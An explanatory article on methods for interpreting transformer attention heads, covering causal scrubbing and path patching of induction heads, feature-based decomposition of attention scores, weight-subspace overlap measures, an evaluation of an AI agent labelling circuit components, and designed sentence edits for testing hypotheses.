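Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests claims about the information behind a pattern. The analyst specifies which parts of the computation matter and what information each part depends on. The method then replaces everything else with values from a different, randomly chosen text. If the analyst's hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

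Redwood's researchers tried this on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Head 0.0 looked like a previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 looked like induction heads. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to be useful. Running the two induction heads on an unrelated text raised this loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores below are shares of that increase.

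They began with the textbook account of induction. If " purple lamp" appears in a text and " purple" comes up again, this account makes three claims:

- The query depends only on the second " purple".
- The key at " lamp" depends only on what head 0.0 writes there about the previous token.
- The value depends only on " lamp".

They tested each claim separately, then all three together, and refined the hypothesis several times:

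| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads can pass on the current token, and the previous one for keys | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads also keep their real attention | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but for queries, three of those heads attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
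| 5. As 4, with some exceptions for head 0.0 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The errors compound, since in every row the product of the three separate scores is within two percentage points of the combined score. Three claims that each score fairly well can therefore make a poor explanation together.

The first refinement helped because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token. They write transformed copies of it to the residual stream, and the induction heads use those copies as well as the original. The second refinement allows for matches of more than one token.

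The third and fourth deal with heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to earlier copies of the current token. At " Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attends to every " Democratic" so far. Its pattern varies a lot between texts, but its output doesn't, because the values in this layer contain no position information, so all copies of a token have the same value. Making these heads attend only to the current token therefore worked almost as well for the queries as leaving their patterns unchanged.

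Head 0.0 also has exceptions. At "ve" in "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually after quotation marks and after "a" or "an", and at full stops and "to". The fifth hypothesis, which allows for these cases, raised the score for the keys from 91% to 94%.

The third hypothesis has the highest score, but it leaves the attention of four heads unexplained. A hypothesis that everything in the model matters would recover 100% of the loss and explain nothing, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of how much the hypothesis rules out.

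### Queries, keys and values one at a time

Path patching is a simpler form of causal scrubbing that needs only two texts. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find out which earlier heads influence a later head, and by which route. To test whether one head affects another head's query:

1. Run the model on the original text and on a second text, and save the activations.
2. Run the original again, but compute the later head's query as if the earlier head had produced its output from the second text. The later head's key and value stay the same, and so do the outputs of any attention heads in between.
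3. Let the rest of the model run normally, and measure the change in the later head's attention or in the prediction.

The same procedure works for the key and the value, although only the query and the key can explain the pattern.

The four explanations predict different patching results. If a head attends by distance, patching in information about different words should have little effect through either route. If it attends by token identity, the tokens at the two positions should be enough to determine its attention. If it attends by grammar, it should depend on earlier components that work out the words' roles. If it follows the model's prediction, it should depend, through its query, on the components that produced that prediction, as L10H7 does on the name movers.

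Considering what information each position could contain often helps. Wang and colleagues started with the name movers' queries because "Mary" appears before "John" is repeated, so the key at "Mary" can't contain information about the repetition, but the query at the end of the sentence can.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to whole sets of routes and tested similar hypotheses about induction. They used the absolute change in loss at each token, so that improvements on some tokens couldn't cancel out damage to others. By this stricter measure, applied to all tokens instead of a selection, the textbook account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding the copies of the current token raised this to 48.6%, and allowing matches of up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%.

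Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked for individual tokens that the patched model predicted badly. Many were words that had already appeared in the text, and head 1.5 seemed to promote them even without a match. The researchers call this parroting, meaning that the head attends to tokens that are generally likely to be repeated. When they let the head's key depend directly on the source token, the hypothesis explained 73.5%.

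Head 1.5 therefore seems to combine induction with a simple preference for certain tokens, which an induction score wouldn't show.

A high score also doesn't mean the explanation is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. If five identical components vote and three votes decide the result, a hypothesis that includes only three of them would score 100%.

The choice of second text also affects the result. Given prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", GPT-2 Small predicted a number with 88.1% probability on average. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, but replacing that input with the one from a prompt containing a different number left it at 88.0%. The head may help the model detect that a number is present without passing on which number it is.

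### Splitting a score into reasons

Path patching can show which head supplied some information, but not what the information was. Kamath and colleagues address this by using sparse autoencoders to write the vectors at the destination and the source as sums of features. Suppose the destination has features f_a with strengths x_a, and the source has features g_b with strengths y_b. Leaving out the division by √d, the score is:

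score = Σ_a Σ_b x_a y_b (f_aᵀ W_QK g_b) + terms for biases and errors

The errors are what the features don't capture. Each of the other terms is a possible reason for the attention, such as the match on "Mary" in the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt. The method also calculates how much of one feature's influence on a later feature passes through each head, which helps analysts choose which heads to examine.

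Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The heads that retrieve "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where it entered the QK circuits of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead.

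The heads that carried information from "Aunt" to the following "Sally" look like previous-token heads in this sentence, but the largest terms in their scores matched a first name with a title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". That suggests they were responding to content. Kamath and colleagues didn't examine the effect of position, so distance may have mattered as well.

Researchers also changed heads' attention without changing the text. When the model judges whether a banana is a given colour, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the colour fits, and another group does so if it doesn't. On a prompt containing "yellow", the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature in these heads' queries and added a "red" one. The first group then attended less to "banana" and the second group more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

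These explanations are only as good as the features. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) avoid autoencoders by looking for one chosen property at a time. They multiply queries q by keys k and compare pairs that match on the property with pairs that don't, while keeping other properties balanced:

difference = average of q kᵀ for matching pairs − average of q kᵀ for other pairs

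The result is a matrix, and its strongest directions show where the head's queries and keys encode the property.

Lee and colleagues used this to separate order of mention from word identity in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. Their prompts listed nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. In the heads that found the right box, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it.

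They could then split each score into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the head relied more on identity than on order. The remainder is a sign that something is missing, but the method can't identify the missing property unless the analyst thinks to test it.

Both methods explain scores, so they can miss competition between sources. Luger and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to A if it is present and otherwise to B, because A scores higher. B's score is the same in both cases, so breaking it down can't explain why the head attends to B only when A is absent.

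*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) searches the outputs of earlier components for the features that cause a head to attend to a token. It compares the head's attention score for that token with the average score for the others, which partly accounts for the competition between tokens for attention.

### Finding a hypothesis to test

All these tests need a reasonable hypothesis, and a few familiar prompts may suggest the wrong one. HeadVis, the tool that Luger and colleagues developed at Anthropic, helps analysts examine a head on a wide range of text first. A typical investigation goes like this:

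1. Plot the model's heads by measures such as induction score, and choose one with an extreme value.
2. Look at where it attends in many different texts.
3. Plot its queries, keys and outputs to see whether they form separate clusters.
4. Break down some of its scores into features.
5. Write new sentences to test the resulting hypothesis.

One head they found this way seemed at first to do ordinary induction. But it also attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. The main term in the attention score matched the vowel sound in "gleam" with a feature for a line break after that sound. The OV circuit then promoted another line break. The head copies like an ordinary induction head, but it can match sounds as well as tokens. A test on random tokens would be unlikely to reveal this.

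For the head that attends from a country to a foreign city, they also compared the queries and keys directly. After subtracting the averages, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the query and key matrices turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

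This is good evidence for one rule in the head's weights. But many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text didn't clearly follow the rule, so the rule only partly describes the head.

### Which heads could feed which?

GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and path patching every pair on many kinds of text would take a long time. The Projection Kernel narrows the search using only the model's weights (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*).

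The residual stream in GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, but each head writes to a subspace with only 64. Its queries, keys and values each read from a 64-dimensional subspace too. If an earlier head writes mostly to directions that a later head's keys read, the earlier head can influence where the later one attends. The Projection Kernel measures this overlap:

PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

Here θ₁ is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. PK is 1 for two perpendicular walls, which share only the line where they meet. In GPT-2 Small, PK is 64 for two identical subspaces and averages 64² / 768, or about 5.3, for two random ones.

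An older measure, the composition score, gives more weight to directions in which the matrices have large effects. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared it with PK in a two-layer model with two strong previous-token heads. PK clearly linked both heads to the main induction head, while the composition score clearly linked only one.

In GPT-2 Small, PK was high between the previous-token head L4H11 and the keys of induction heads, as expected. It was also high between L10H7 and the queries of L11H10, which fits the evidence that L10H7 affects how much L11H10 suppresses. L4H7 stood out because it overlapped with so many other heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked its attention pattern and found that it mostly attends to the current position.

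PK shows that one head could influence another, but not what information passes between them or on which texts. It also misses some links. For example, the induction heads and S-inhibition heads work together in the name circuit, but the overlap between the induction heads' outputs and the S-inhibition heads' keys is small. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many larger models share keys and values between heads, which makes PK harder to apply.

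### Can an AI agent assign the labels?

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, the heads and other components of six circuits that researchers had already described. The agent could examine attention patterns, use the logit lens, patch activations and write new prompts. It used these tools about 14 times for each component before deciding what the component did.

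A second model then compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better than the same model given a fixed set of results and one attempt to answer.

Agreement with published work was a poor test because Claude could recite much of the name circuit from memory, including the head numbers. To check whether it also used the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into them. Claude's accuracy fell sharply when noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

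The published labels could also be wrong. Researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, not counting attention to the start token.

They therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They exchanged QK circuits and OV circuits separately, then measured how well each grouping put interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the researchers' groups for the name circuit scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28.

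Exchanging weights tests function more directly than comparing descriptions, but it has the same weakness as a narrow set of attention patterns. Haklay and colleagues used 40 prompts for each task, and two heads with different rules could be interchangeable on all 40 if the rules select the same tokens.

### Four edits to one sentence

Well-chosen edits can prevent this kind of coincidence. In "All's fair in love and", a head attends from " and" to " love". Distance, token identity, grammatical role and the model's prediction could each explain this, but induction can't, because " and" hasn't appeared before. The table shows where each explanation predicts the head will attend after an edit, and contains no measurements.

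| Edit | Distance | Token identity | Grammatical role | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words: "All's fair in love, they say, and" | The second comma | " love" | " love" | " love", if the model still predicts it |
| Replace the noun: "All's fair in chess and" | " chess" | No preference for " chess" | " chess" | " chess", if the model now predicts it |
| Change the role of " love": "Both the people I love and" | " love" | " love" | " people" | " love", if the model still predicts it |
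| Change the prediction from " love" to " fair", with the text fixed | " love" | " love" | " love" | " fair" |

The third edit needs "Both" because the head has no access to the words after " and". Without "Both", the next word might be "admire", and " love" would still be the first of the joined items. "Both" makes it much more likely that " and" joins "the people I love" to another group of people.

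The first three edits may also change what the model predicts, so an analyst should check the provisional prediction with the logit lens after each one. The fourth edit avoids this problem by changing only the head's query. The analyst removes the part of the query's input along the unembedding vector for " love" and adds a similar amount along the one for " fair". L10H7's attention might move only partly, because its query also uses information outside those directions.

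Changing " and" to " or" would separate the broad and narrow forms of token identity. The attention should stay the same if the head attends to " love" from any token, and fall if it responds only to the pair.

The scores are worth recording as well as the weights. After the noun changes to " chess", for example, a large weight on " chess" could simply mean that the other tokens scored even lower.

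The results may also fall between the predictions in two columns. If the score for " love" depends partly on distance and partly on the model's prediction, either inserting words or removing the prediction should lower the score without eliminating the preference. An analyst who expected a single cause might then wrongly reject both.
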